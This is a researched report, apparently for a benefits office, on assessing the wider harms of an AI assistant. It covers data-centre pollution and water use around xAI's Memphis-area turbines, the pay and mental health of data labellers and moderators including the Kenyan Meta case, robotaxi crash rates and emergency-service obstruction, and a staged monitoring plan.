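Judge Debra M. Brown rejected the Justice Department's request on 19 October and xAI's on 30 October, as Stan (2026) reported in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*. Brown held that the turbines are not exempt as mobile sources under the federal rules that Mississippi has adopted, and that the regulator's view did not bind the court. The case continues, and the NAACP wants pollution controls and penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. It can win without proving that the turbines made any particular person ill, so a victory would not be evidence of how much illness they caused.

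Residents have also filed a proposed class action over power plant noise. xAI and SpaceX call several of its claims legally flawed, according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Say Power Plant Noise Suit Claims Are 'Flawed'*. To assess noise, an investigator would take readings at people's homes, especially at night.

### Water supply and electricity bills

A data centre can cause problems for a town whose only water source is already overstretched, even though data centres use a very small share of the water in the United States. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research centre, estimated that they consumed about 66 billion litres directly in 2023, well under 0.1% of what the country takes from rivers, lakes and wells in a year. Power plants use a good deal more to supply them with electricity. An assessor should compare a data centre's demand on the hottest days with what the local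 supply can provide, and find out whether the centre uses drinking water or recycled wastewater.

Memphis draws its drinking water from an aquifer, a layer of water-bearing rock and sand. xAI promised an $80 million plant to recycle wastewater for cooling, but paused construction in April 2026 to finish Colossus 2 first. According to Pallone, the city's mayor later announced that work might not resume until March 2027. A SpaceX executive had forecast that the company's recycling plants, which do not yet exist, would protect about 4.7 billion gallons of aquifer water a year. To find out whether the data centres are harming the supply, an assessor would need records of water levels and of pumping by every large user.

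Electricity bills can spread the cost of a data centre across several states. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C., holds auctions that pay power plants to be available when demand is high, and customers across the region cover the cost through their bills. In 2025 PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, estimated that existing and expected data centres had raised the cost of the 2025–26 auction by $9.3 billion, to $14.7 billion.

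The monitor reached this figure by removing data centres' demand from the auction and recalculating the price. The calculation is sound for a single auction, but plant closures and changes to the auction rules also tightened supply, so removing one of those might also have cut the price. The figure covers data centres of all kinds, and the split between AI and other computing is unclear. Some states are considering rules that make data centres pay more of the costs they cause. The Environmental Protection Network points out that such rules can protect other customers' bills without reducing pollution.

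### Revenue, jobs and cleaner power

A data centre can bring a county substantial tax revenue, but total investment is a poor measure of local benefit because much of the money for an AI data centre goes to chips made elsewhere. Mississippi's governor cited about $20 billion of xAI investment in the state when asking the court to dismiss the NAACP's case. At least ten states each give up more than $100 million a year through tax breaks for data centres, according to the Environmental Protection Network. An assessor should look for tax revenue after these breaks and count permanent local jobs separately from construction work.

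Cleaner equipment could prevent much of the harm. Qiang and colleagues estimate that adding SCR to every turbine without it would cut the Southaven deaths by 88%. Turbines with SCR emit less NOx per megawatt-hour than the power plants that would otherwise meet the extra demand. The permanent plant would still do some damage. *New study finds proposed xAI gas plant could worsen regional air pollution* (2026), a press release from the Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents the NAACP, cites an estimate of tens of millions of dollars in damage a year.

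It is also unclear whether grid electricity would have been less harmful to health overall than the temporary turbines. Per megawatt-hour, the turbines' NOx does about 3.6 times as much damage as the grid's. But when sulphur dioxide and directly emitted particles are included, the total damage is about equal in the study's main model, because coal plants supply part of the grid's power. Using the grid would still have moved much of the pollution away from southern Memphis.

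Companies can also move computing work to places where generating electricity does less harm. Han and colleagues simulated this for one company's US data centres and found that it cut the health cost by 26% but carbon emissions by only about 1%. They assumed that each site could use up to 1.5 times its normal energy, which may be optimistic. Among the company's 13 locations, those with lower carbon emissions tended to have slightly higher health costs. So a supplier's claim to use low-carbon power is weak evidence that people living nearby breathe clean air.

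### What residents' evidence and votes can show

Residents can supply evidence that official monitors miss. Tests by the city of Memphis found no dangerous pollution, but critics questioned the method. Memphis Community Against Pollution, a residents' group, then announced plans to install its own sensors, according to 512 Pixels' *'Memphis Community Against Pollution' Launching Air Quality Tests*. Inexpensive sensors can run for months in places without an official monitor, but their readings can drift or change with humidity, so the group would need to check them regularly against a high-quality instrument. Residents' diaries of noise, smells and symptoms can help investigators decide when and where to measure.

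Public hearings are better evidence of what people fear or value than of how much harm occurs. More than 200 residents attended a hearing on the Southaven plant in February 2026, and none spoke in favour, according to a protest letter from the NAACP (2026). The NAACP (2026) said in a press release that the board approved the permit three weeks later, at a meeting on an election day, nearly three hours from the affected communities. The regulator said it had carefully considered all public comments, according to TechRepublic's *Elon Musk's AI Power Plant Approved in Mississippi, Sparking Community Backlash* (2026).

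People with strong objections are more likely to attend a hearing, so unanimous opposition in the room does not show that the whole town agreed. It also doesn't show how much pollution anyone received. But the objections can reveal hazards the assessor had not considered, and a good consultation record shows what officials changed in response. In Southaven, the distance to the final meeting is a reason to doubt that officials heard from everyone affected.

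A local vote has similar limits. Residents may accept harm in exchange for lower taxes, or reject a fairly clean project because they dislike the company. They may also vote without knowing the site's emissions or water use, because developers often require officials to sign nondisclosure agreements. A vote also excludes people who live outside the local boundary, so a ballot in Southaven would have left out the Tennessee residents who make up two-thirds of the most affected population. A vote can be a legitimate way to decide whether to build, but the assessor still has to measure the harm.

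### What the benefits office can find out

The benefits office can roughly estimate its own share of the harm. Han and colleagues' 2023 figures work out at about $38 of health damage per megawatt-hour. At that rate, 4.8 megawatt-hours of ordinary queries would cause about $180 of damage a year. In the extreme case, where an agent handles every query, 3,000 megawatt-hours would cause about $113,000. These estimates use US averages, and Han and colleagues found that the health cost of training the same model could differ tenfold between locations.

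To learn what the neighbours of each site experience, the office needs more than the locations it has already requested. It should also ask the seller:

- Which utilities supply each site?
- Does any site have its own turbines or generators, how many hours a year do they run, and what pollution controls do they have?
- Does every unit have an air permit, or does the company rely on an exemption?
- How much water does each site use on its busiest day, and from which source?
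- Has anyone filed a complaint or lawsuit over air, noise or water?

An analyst who has the site's address could check most of the answers in a few days. Air permits, court papers and council minutes are often public, and a map shows how close the nearest homes, schools and air monitors are. The analyst should check the date of every record, because a site can change quickly. The Southaven site went from 27 turbines to 57 in less than two months in 2026. If the site relies on an exemption, the office can require the seller to report any ruling against that exemption.

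Suppliers often route queries between sites, so the seller may be unable to say which site handled a given letter, but it can list the sites that might have. If the seller will name only a grid region, the office can estimate the harm from that region's power plants, but it should record the harm around the data centre as unknown.

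## Assessing the conditions of data workers, moderators and miners

The people who label a model's training data are harder to trace than its data centres, because they rarely appear in public records and few developers mention them in release reports. To learn about their working conditions, the benefits office needs the contractors' names, which it has already requested, and evidence from sources that neither the seller nor the contractors control.

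### The human work behind the assistant

Before a model can draft a usable letter, people write example answers for it to imitate, label text as harmful or harmless, and rate its answers so that the developer can improve them. Moderators review violent and sexual material on social media, and companies can use their decisions to train automatic filters. Other workers handle cases that a supposedly automatic system cannot. In 2024 the news site The Information reported that about 1,000 people in India had helped to run Amazon's "Just Walk Out" shops, where cameras and sensors replace the checkout. Amazon replied that the workers mostly labelled data and checked only a small minority of purchases. Miners extract the metals for the hardware, and factory workers assemble the servers.

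For each kind of work, the assessor follows the contracts from the developer down to whoever pays the worker. The payer may be an outsourcing company with its own offices, a subcontractor, or an online platform that distributes small tasks to people at home. At each level, the assessor asks who sets the pace, who can dismiss the worker, and who pays for treatment if the work makes the worker ill.

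Mines are the hardest to trace because smelters mix ore from many of them. The office can ask the hardware maker for a list of its smelters and check which have passed an independent audit, but the Chimet gold case shows that illegally mined metal can get past these audits.

Published totals for mining also need careful reading. Thomas and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 40,000 children work in cobalt mining in the Democratic Republic of Congo, which produces over 70% of the world's cobalt. The number matches a 2014 UNICEF estimate for all mines in the south of the country, so it is probably old and may include children who mine other minerals. Most cobalt goes into batteries, many of them for phones and cars. The figure is evidence of serious harm in an industry that supplies AI, but it doesn't show how much of that harm AI causes.

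### Choosing a standard

"Poor conditions" is too vague to check. An assessor can compare the evidence with four more specific standards:

- International labour norms. The International Labour Organization (ILO) is the United Nations agency for work. The ILO's *Convention concerning Decent Work in the Platform Economy* (2026) repeats its five fundamental principles: freedom to organise and bargain collectively, a safe and healthy workplace, and an end to forced labour, child labour and discrimination.
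- A local living wage, which covers a family's food, housing, health care and other basic needs. The legal minimum may be much lower.
- Exposure limits. Disturbing content has no widely accepted limit comparable to those for noise or radiation, so the assessor has to propose one, such as a maximum number of hours a day and a right to refuse the worst material.
- Access to care from a clinician who does not report to the employer, continuing after the job ends.

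The assessor should divide pay by all the hours a worker has to be available. If a labeller earns $6 for two hours of tasks but spends another hour waiting for tasks to appear, the real rate is $2 an hour, not $3.

### What each kind of evidence can show

| Evidence | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Company codes and supplier audits | What a company has promised, and what an auditor saw on the day | Managers can prepare for the visit, and the auditor may never see subcontractors |
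| Scored assessments | How companies compare on the same criteria | A low score may reflect bad conditions or a refusal to supply evidence |
| Surveys | How common a problem is among those who answer | People with grievances may be more likely to answer |
| Interviews and worker-led inquiries | How a harm happens, including practices an outsider would not think to ask about | A few accounts cannot show how common the practice is |
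| Medical records | Which illnesses people have and how severe they are | They may not separate the job from other causes |
| Court records | Contracts, sworn statements and answers under cross-examination | Claims remain allegations until a court decides, which may take years |

Fairwork's scores are the best-known assessments of online work platforms. A company can earn up to ten points, two each for fair pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. Researchers study documents, interview managers and workers, and award a point only if they find enough evidence for it. Companies can earn more points by improving their practices during the assessment. This helps workers, but the score then reflects how a company acts when it knows it is being assessed.

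In worker-led inquiries, the workers choose the questions. The Data Workers' Inquiry, launched in 2024, supports data workers in several countries who investigate their own workplaces. These workers have access and knowledge that an auditor lacks. But they may have a stake in the findings, so the assessor should look for documents that support what they report.

### Why audits miss abuse

In September 2012, a fire killed more than 250 people at Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi with barred windows and locked exits. A few weeks earlier, the factory had obtained a certificate under SA8000, a leading labour standard. The Italian certifier had relied on a local firm to inspect it. Survivors told The New York Times that managers knew about inspections in advance and threatened to fire workers who did not lie about conditions.

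*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 supplier audits. Auditors reported fewer violations when they had visited the factory before, when they had less training or experience, and when the supplier, rather than the buyer, paid for the audit. The study compared audits with one another, so it could not count violations that every auditor missed.

These audits covered physical workplaces. Data work can be harder to inspect, because an auditor who visits a contractor's office will not meet people who label text at home for a subcontractor. In a better audit, auditors would arrive unannounced, interview workers off site in their own language, and compare the payroll with workers' payslips and login records.

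### What data workers report

In 2025 the Communications Workers of America, a trade union, and TechEquity, an advocacy group, published *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 data workers in the United States. The median respondent earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year if they worked every week. About 86% worried about paying their bills, and a quarter relied on public assistance. The survey shows that poorly paid data work also exists in rich countries. But the sample was not random, and a union's survey may attract workers who are unhappy with their jobs, so the percentages can't be generalized to all American data workers.

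Equidem, a labour rights group, interviewed 113 data labellers and moderators in countries including Colombia, Ghana and Kenya for *Scroll. Click. Suffer.* (2025). It recorded more than 60 cases of serious psychological harm, including depression, insomnia and post-traumatic stress disorder. The interviews are good evidence that similar problems occur in several countries and companies. They can't be used to estimate the rate of illness, because Equidem did not choose its interviewees at random.

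Workers who fear reprisal may understate a problem. *In Nairobi’s Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) changes one moderator's name to protect his safety. Other workers may refuse to talk because they have signed confidentiality agreements or need a reference. An assessor can reduce error by finding workers through several routes, including people who liked the job, and by checking whether workers who don't know each other describe the same practice.

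Coldicutt and colleagues conclude that conditions in labelling and moderation "frequently violate international labour standards". The surveys and interviews support the conclusion that violations are widespread, but how often they occur is still a judgement, because nobody has a complete list of data workers to sample at random.

### The moderators' case in Kenya

The best-documented dispute concerns people in Nairobi who moderated Facebook content for Sama, an outsourcing company based in San Francisco. The case is about social media, but Sama also labelled disturbing text for OpenAI.

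Daniel Motaung, a former moderator, sued Facebook's owner, Meta, and its contractor Sama in May 2022. He alleged human trafficking, irregular pay, inadequate mental health support and union busting. In January 2023, Meta decided to close the moderation centre, and two months later 183 moderators sued over their dismissal, according to a history of the litigation by Nothias. They also alleged that Meta had told its next contractor not to hire them.

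Meta argued that it was not based in Kenya and did not employ the moderators. In June 2023 a judge called Meta their "true employer", partly because they did their work in its software, and ordered it to provide psychiatric care. Foxglove (2023), a British campaign group that supports the moderators, called this "a massive victory", but the orders were interim. Mediation then failed, and in December the court declined to hold Meta in contempt. The Star's *Kenya judge finds Meta is not in contempt of court* (2023) reports that Sama said it had always followed Kenyan law and provided mental health services.

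The Court of Appeal ruled in September 2024 that the cases could proceed in Kenya. A labour judge later refused to pause the moderators' case while Meta sought a Supreme Court appeal, as Mwananchi's *Kenyan judge declines to suspend case against Facebook* reported. On 22 April 2026 the labour court ordered a Meta executive and several people who had given written statements for Sama to be cross-examined, according to Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026). The moderators, now 187, dispute the executive's statement that Meta took no part in hiring or dismissing them. The questioning could produce evidence about Meta's control that a supplier audit would probably miss.

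The court had not set a hearing date at that point. Ngugi (2026) reports in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* that in November 2026 The Oversight Lab, a human rights group, was still calling for compensation and tighter regulation of outsourcing. The orders so far have mostly settled who can be sued and who must testify, so the claims about working conditions remain allegations.

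The case has also produced medical evidence. Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital, examined 144 of the moderators and diagnosed PTSD in all of them. He classed it as severe or extremely severe in 81%, according to reports in December 2024. All 144 were suing and had volunteered for the examination, and no one had examined them before they started the job. Some came from countries with recent wars, which may also have caused trauma. The figures therefore don't show how common PTSD is among moderators in general. But losing a job does not usually cause PTSD, so the dismissals are unlikely to explain so many severe cases.

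### Pay compared with local alternatives

Companies that outsource this work can reply that it pays better than other jobs nearby, and there is some evidence for this. ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court* gives the Nairobi moderators' pay as $414 a month, which was roughly four times the city's legal minimum for a general labourer. *Evaluating Sama's Training and Job Programs in Nairobi, Kenya* (Atkin, Schoar and Wahnschafft, 2021) reported a randomised trial in which people who received training and a job referral from Sama later earned more, on average, than a control group. The trial is strong evidence about earnings because chance decided who got the offer, but it measured a general programme and not the effect of moderating violent material.

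TIME magazine reported in January 2023 that Sama's labellers on a project for OpenAI took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, when the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52. Under the contract, OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour. Sama said that workers could earn up to $3.74 after tax, and that the $12.50 also covered buildings, benefits and supervisors. A customer therefore can't infer wages from the contract price and has to ask what workers take home.

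Higher pay also doesn't resolve a complaint about illness. According to Nothias, the Nairobi moderators want the kind of mental health support that Facebook offers employees in other countries. Even if a job is the best one available, it can cause harm that the employer could prevent at modest cost.

The argument is stronger against boycotts. When Meta closed the Nairobi centre, more than 200 people lost their jobs, and many were left without work permits. A benefits office could do similar damage by making its supplier drop a contractor, so it should usually ask for better conditions first.

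### Labour and due-diligence law

The ILO adopted its convention on platform work on 12 June 2026 by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions, according to Labour Review's *The ILO Convention on Platform Labour*. It covers online and in-person platform workers, whatever their employment status, and includes intermediaries in a subcontracting chain. It requires governments to take measures to prevent work-related injury and illness. WageIndicator's *A Historic Milestone for Platform Workers Worldwide* counts online data annotation for AI as platform work, so the convention should benefit many home-based labellers.

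The convention binds a country only after that country ratifies it, as Eurofound's *Adoption of ILO Convention No. 193* (2026) notes. A government may also exclude limited categories of platforms or workers after consulting employers and unions. The convention defines platforms as using automated decision-making systems to organise or facilitate work on request, so a moderator with an ordinary job in an outsourcing company's office might fall outside it and would then depend on national labour law.

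The European Union's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive will require very large companies to look for human rights abuses in their supply chains and act on what they find. An amending law, in force since 18 March 2026 according to DLA Piper's *EU Council approves Omnibus I Directive*, greatly reduced its reach. The directive originally covered EU companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover, and now covers those with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion, according to Eubelius' *Omnibus I package*. Non-EU companies are covered if their turnover in the EU exceeds €1.5 billion. All covered companies have until July 2029 to comply.

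A large model developer or cloud company may meet these thresholds, but the benefits office does not have to comply because it is a public body, and a small seller probably doesn't either. The European Parliament's *Certain corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements (Omnibus I)* allows a company to start with harms involving its direct business partners when harms are equally likely or equally severe in several places. This sensibly limits the work, but it could delay attention to the subcontractors that auditors already tend to miss.

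Separate EU rules cover some of the hardware. Importers of tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold must check for links to armed conflict, but this requirement does not cover cobalt. From December 2027 the EU will also ban products made with forced labour. The ban could apply to a server, but it is less clear how it would apply to a labelling service.

National law can also change while a case is under way. In Kenya, 35 technology workers have challenged a bill that they link to a presidential promise to protect Sama from lawsuits, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya tech workers challenge bill that prioritizes foreign investment over worker rights*.

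### Effects on safety training data

Working conditions may also affect the model. Developers use people's judgements of which answers are harmful to help train models to refuse dangerous requests. A tired or rushed rater may approve a harmful answer, and the model may then learn to give similar ones.

In September 2025 The Guardian interviewed people who rated answers from Google's AI for a contractor. One said the time allowed for a task had fallen from 30 minutes to 15, although a task could involve checking about 500 words. Google replied that ratings are one of many pieces of information it uses and do not directly affect its models. The interviews show how time pressure could lower the quality of ratings, but they don't measure the effect.

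Workers who are paid by the task also have a reason to automate it. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that 33–46% of 44 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk used a language model when asked to summarise medical abstracts. Today's models might improve some summaries, but using one to produce a safety rating defeats the rating's purpose, which is to find out what a person thinks of the answer being rated.

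Raising pay may not improve the quality of the work. In *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"* (2009), Mason and Watts found that higher pay led online workers to complete more tasks but not to do them more accurately. Enough time, clear instructions and a way to question a bad guideline may matter more. These studies used simple tasks, so they are only indirect evidence about safety training. The case for a living wage rests mainly on fairness to the workers.

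### Seeking a remedy

Once the benefits office has the contractors' names, an analyst can search for lawsuits, union statements and Fairwork scores in a day or two. The office should also ask the seller to find out:

- what a typical worker takes home per hour, including waiting time
- how many hours a day people view disturbing material, and whether they can refuse it
- who provides mental health care, and for how long after someone leaves
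- whether confidentiality agreements allow workers to talk to doctors, unions, regulators and assessors

If the answers reveal abuse, the office can ask for unpaid wages, treatment and a deadline for improvement, and have someone independent ask the workers whether they received the wages and treatment. If the seller does nothing, the office can use the exit clause in its contract. The contract should also prohibit retaliation against anyone who gave evidence, because seeing witnesses lose their jobs would discourage others from speaking.

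## Observing effects on bystanders, institutions and public services

The benefits office can ask about data centres and labelling contractors before it signs a contract. But it can only observe the assistant's effects on claimants, and on the services that deal with its mistakes, once caseworkers are using it. Driverless taxis are a well-documented case for studying such effects. They share the streets with people who never chose to use them, US companies must report their crashes, and San Francisco has recorded some of the trouble they cause for its fire engines and buses.

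### Crash rates per mile

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, compared human drivers with cars run by Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, from 2021 to 2024. They work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group funded by insurers. The comparison was difficult mainly because people often don't report minor collisions to the police, while driverless car companies had to report almost any contact. So they read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it.

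The companies' 1,692 reports covered 977 separate incidents. Teoh and colleagues removed those on private land, those that were not really crashes and those in which a person was driving. They judged 159 of the remaining 736 serious enough to count, and 64 of those 159 involved a Waymo car with no human driver. No other company published enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate.

| Crashes per million miles, excluding freeways | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
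|---|---|---|---|
| All four cities | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| Crashes with injuries, all four cities | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower |

The Austin rate comes from only two Waymo crashes. No one died in Waymo's 50 million miles, but human drivers would have been involved in only about one fatal crash over that distance, so the absence of deaths is weak evidence. Nearly half of the 64 Waymo cars were empty, so fewer people could be hurt, which partly explains the low injury rate.

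Waymo's own comparison covers 271 million miles up to June 2026 and reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries. This is very close to the overall result from Teoh and colleagues, but the two studies use very different baselines. For San Francisco, Waymo assumes that human drivers would have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo's baseline gives more weight to the streets its cars use most and includes an estimate of unreported crashes. Waymo reports a 90% reduction for the city, compared with 76% in the independent study.

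Together, the studies are strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers where they currently operate, but they provide no evidence about other companies. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) can cover every company that files reports because it compares types of crash instead of rates. This comparison can't show how often a company's cars crash, since two companies could have the same mix of types even if one's cars crashed ten times as often.

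### Blocked fire engines and ambulances

A stopped car that delays an ambulance does not appear in crash statistics. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and many driverless taxis stopped in the road. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Firefighters at the substation had to move a Waymo car to make room for other crews, and another car blocked a unit on its way to a burning building. Emergency dispatchers spent more than two and a half hours on calls to Waymo's hotline, mostly on hold, while handling about 40% more emergency calls than usual.

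The previous Saturday is a poor baseline because there was no blackout that day. Human drivers probably blocked some streets too, but nobody counted those cases. The count of 42 incidents is also too low, because city staff put emergency work ahead of paperwork.

Waymo disclosed that 829 of its cars were in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes. In 96% of cases the car drove on by itself. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, later wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, apparently because it counted stops as cars. Waymo kept the locations and lengths of the stops confidential, so the city could not work out which ones mattered. A three-minute stop on a quiet street may harm nobody, but one outside a fire station could lead to someone's death.

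Driverless cars also obstruct emergency crews for reasons other than blackouts. In July 2026 NHTSA (2026), the US road safety regulator, told developers in a letter that it had found a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews. The cars had driven into emergency scenes and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. The letter gives no rate, so it doesn't show whether driverless cars obstruct crews more often per mile than human drivers do. *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026) reports that the state will penalise companies whose cars block emergency crews for more than 30 minutes. Many dangerous delays are shorter than this, so the penalty won't cover them.

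These incidents show how a company can shift costs to the public. A taxi driver can usually move the car when a firefighter shouts. A company that removes the driver saves a wage, but publicly paid firefighters and dispatchers then do some of the driver's work.

### Dependence on remote staff

When a driverless taxi cannot determine how to proceed, it contacts a remote worker, who usually gives advice without steering the car. Waymo has about 70 of these workers on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). About half are based in the Philippines. Only a team in the United States can move a stopped car, as The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reported.

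One worker for 43 cars may be enough when cars need help at different times. But if all 829 cars in the blackout had needed help at the same time, 70 workers would have had about 12 cars each, with nobody left for other cities. Waymo said at a city hearing that a surge in requests had slowed its responses.

Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven self-driving car companies how often remote staff intervene, and all seven refused to answer (*Remote Back Seat Operators*, 2026). Markey, a critic of the industry, takes this as a reason to doubt how autonomous the cars are. The refusals prevent outsiders from estimating how many staff a larger fleet would need, though they don't prove that interventions are frequent. The report also describes a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus after a remote worker gave it incorrect information, although the companies had said that their cars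 would ignore dangerous advice.

### Effects on traffic

Driverless taxis with a low crash rate reduce the total number of crashes only if they replace enough human driving. Since Waymo's crash rate was 32% of the human rate, every 100 miles its cars drive, including empty miles, must replace more than 32 miles of human driving.

Suppose a fleet drives 10 million miles a year and has about 13 crashes. If it replaces 5 million miles of human driving, it prevents about 20 crashes, so the city has about 7 fewer than before. If most passengers would otherwise have walked or taken a bus, it might replace only 2.5 million miles and prevent about 10. The city would then have about 3 more crashes than before, as well as more traffic. This calculation leaves out differences in how severe the crashes are.

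Teoh and colleagues warn that extra traffic could reduce or reverse the safety benefit, but Waymo does not publish how many miles its cars drive empty. Coldicutt and colleagues link automated cars to extra travel, which tends to be greater for rural households. Researchers could measure the effect in a city by surveying passengers about how they would otherwise have travelled, and by comparing traffic and bus times with those in similar cities without driverless taxis.

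### Choosing a study design

The taxi studies rely mainly on reports and official records. An assessor can choose from several other designs.

| Design | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Test of the complete application before launch | Whether the product works on realistic cases | How people use it under daily pressure |
| Staged rollout with a comparison group | How much the system changes an outcome | Effects on services that both groups share |
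| Field observation | What people actually do, including shortcuts | How common the behaviour is |
| Complaints and appeals | Harm that nobody thought to measure | People who don't notice an error or give up |
| Incident database | The kinds of failure that occur in many places | How often they occur |
| Long-term follow-up | Harm that appears late | Whether the system or some other change caused it |

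Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) recommends testing complete applications in realistic environments, with representative data and meaningful thresholds. The benefits office could run past claims through a copy of its whole service, including the queue of documents waiting to be scanned. It should also rehearse emergencies. After driverless cars caused more disruption on the Fourth of July, San Francisco's mayor asked the state to require proof that the cars could handle large crowds, according to KQED, a public broadcaster.

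Field reports can show causes that a count of incidents would leave out. In the San Francisco Fire Department's *Unusual Occurrence* (2022), an officer describes a fire engine that met a rubbish truck stopped in its lane. The engine could normally have driven around it, but a driverless car had stopped beside the truck in the opposite lane, and together the two vehicles blocked the road.

### A randomised trial in breast screening

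Comparison groups are most convincing when researchers choose at random who gets the new system. In a trial in Sweden's public breast screening programme, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two procedures. In the usual procedure, two radiologists read every X-ray. In the other, software rated each X-ray for risk, and only the riskiest went to two radiologists.

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* that 6.4 cancers were detected per 1,000 women in the software group, compared with 5.0 in the other group. Radiologists made 44% fewer readings in the software group, and false alarms were about equally common in both.

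Detecting more cancers is not always a benefit, because some would never have caused illness and treatment can do harm. The researchers therefore also counted cancers diagnosed in the two years between screenings, some of which the first screening may have missed. The final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, showed 1.55 of these cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it. The small difference could be due to chance, but the trial was large enough to make a substantial increase in missed cancers unlikely. The trial tested one product in one part of Sweden, so a hospital with different software or less experienced radiologists would need its own evidence.

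### Robots and workers' health

Researchers usually cannot assign factory robots at random, so *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health* (Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues, 2022) compared parts of the United States with more and less exposure to robots. An increase in exposure of one standard deviation, a common measure of how much areas differ, was associated with about 1.2 fewer injuries per 100 workers a year. But areas with more robots also had larger increases in deaths related to drugs or alcohol, and in mental health problems. In German data that followed the same people over time, exposure to robots was associated with less physically demanding work and no significant change in mental health.

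In *Are They Coming for Us?*, Abeliansky and Beulmann (2019) matched surveys of workers in Germany from 2002 to 2014 with deliveries of robots to 21 manufacturing sectors. They found that when the number of robots per worker rose by 10%, mental health scores fell by 0.59% of a standard deviation. This effect is tiny, but in some sectors the number of robots grew many times over. Worry about job security seemed to explain part of the fall.

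The German evidence is therefore unsettled, and something other than robots may explain part of the American pattern. Most of these machines were also ordinary industrial robots, so the figures do not apply to a chat assistant. The studies are more useful for showing what to measure, because a factory's injury records alone would show an improvement but leave out any harm to the people it no longer employed.

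### Common mistakes in monitoring

An office needs a baseline to tell what its new system has changed. In the British government's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), 20,000 civil servants tried an AI assistant and estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day. These estimates don't show whether the civil servants' work improved, or whether members of the public spent more time correcting it.

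Counting incidents without accounting for the amount of use can make an improving system look worse. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that US incidents in which automated vehicles caused injury or damage rose about 1.9-fold from 2024 to 2025. Miles driven rose about 3.3-fold, so the rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 incidents per million miles. The 2025 mileage is a rough estimate based partly on Waymo's market share.

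To calculate an incident rate, the incident counts and exposure data must also cover the same places. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) calculates 1.67 incidents per million miles, but warns that the incidents come from several jurisdictions and the miles only from California. According to SFCTA, a bill in the US Congress would make companies publish their mileage, unplanned stops and obstruction of emergency vehicles. Researchers could then calculate rates for obstruction as they do for crashes.

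The total number of errors still matters to the services that have to respond to them. If the benefits office sent twice as many letters and wrong ones rose from 100 to 150 a month, its error rate would fall by a quarter, but the appeals team might have 50 more cases a month to handle.

Some harm appears only after the study ends. A claimant who wrongly loses housing support may borrow money for several months before being evicted. An evaluation that ended after 12 weeks would record a late payment but not the eviction.

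Other effects become visible only when many organisations adopt the same system. Suppose 50 offices each send 1,000 appeals a year to a tribunal that can hear 51,000. If they all adopt an assistant that raises appeals by 5%, each office sees 50 more, which could easily be normal variation. But the tribunal receives 52,500, and its backlog grows by 1,500 cases a year. A staged rollout inside one office would not reveal the backlog's effect, because claimants would wait longer whether or not the assistant was used in their case.

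### A monitoring plan for the benefits office

Suppose the office's 2,000 caseworkers are in 40 teams of 50. The office records results for every team for three months before launch, then draws lots to choose ten teams to receive the assistant first. If the results are acceptable after three months, ten more teams start, and so on. If managers plan to raise daily targets once the assistant arrives, they should raise them for the first ten teams too. Otherwise the trial would test an easier arrangement than the one the office intends to use.

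| Measure | Comparison | Frequency | Result that stops the rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong closures in 1,500 randomly chosen cases per group | Teams still waiting | Every three months | The rate is at least 1 percentage point higher with the assistant |
| Planted errors that caseworkers miss, out of 200 | The office's limit of 15,000 missed errors a year | Monthly | Caseworkers miss more than 15 |
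| Successful appeals per 1,000 decisions, grouped by decision date | Teams still waiting | Monthly, following each decision for a year | The rate is 25% higher for three months in a row |
| Waiting times at the tribunal, telephone line and advice charities | The same months last year, and an area without the assistant | Monthly | Waits rise by 20% and the office's errors are a likely cause |
| Caseworkers' sick leave and reported stress | Teams still waiting, and the same teams before launch | Every three months | Either rises by 20% more than in the waiting teams |
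| Urgent payments on a planned day without the assistant | A normal day | Twice a year | Any urgent payment goes out late |
| Claimants who lose a home or a month's income after an error | An investigation of each case | Immediately | The assistant contributed to even one case |

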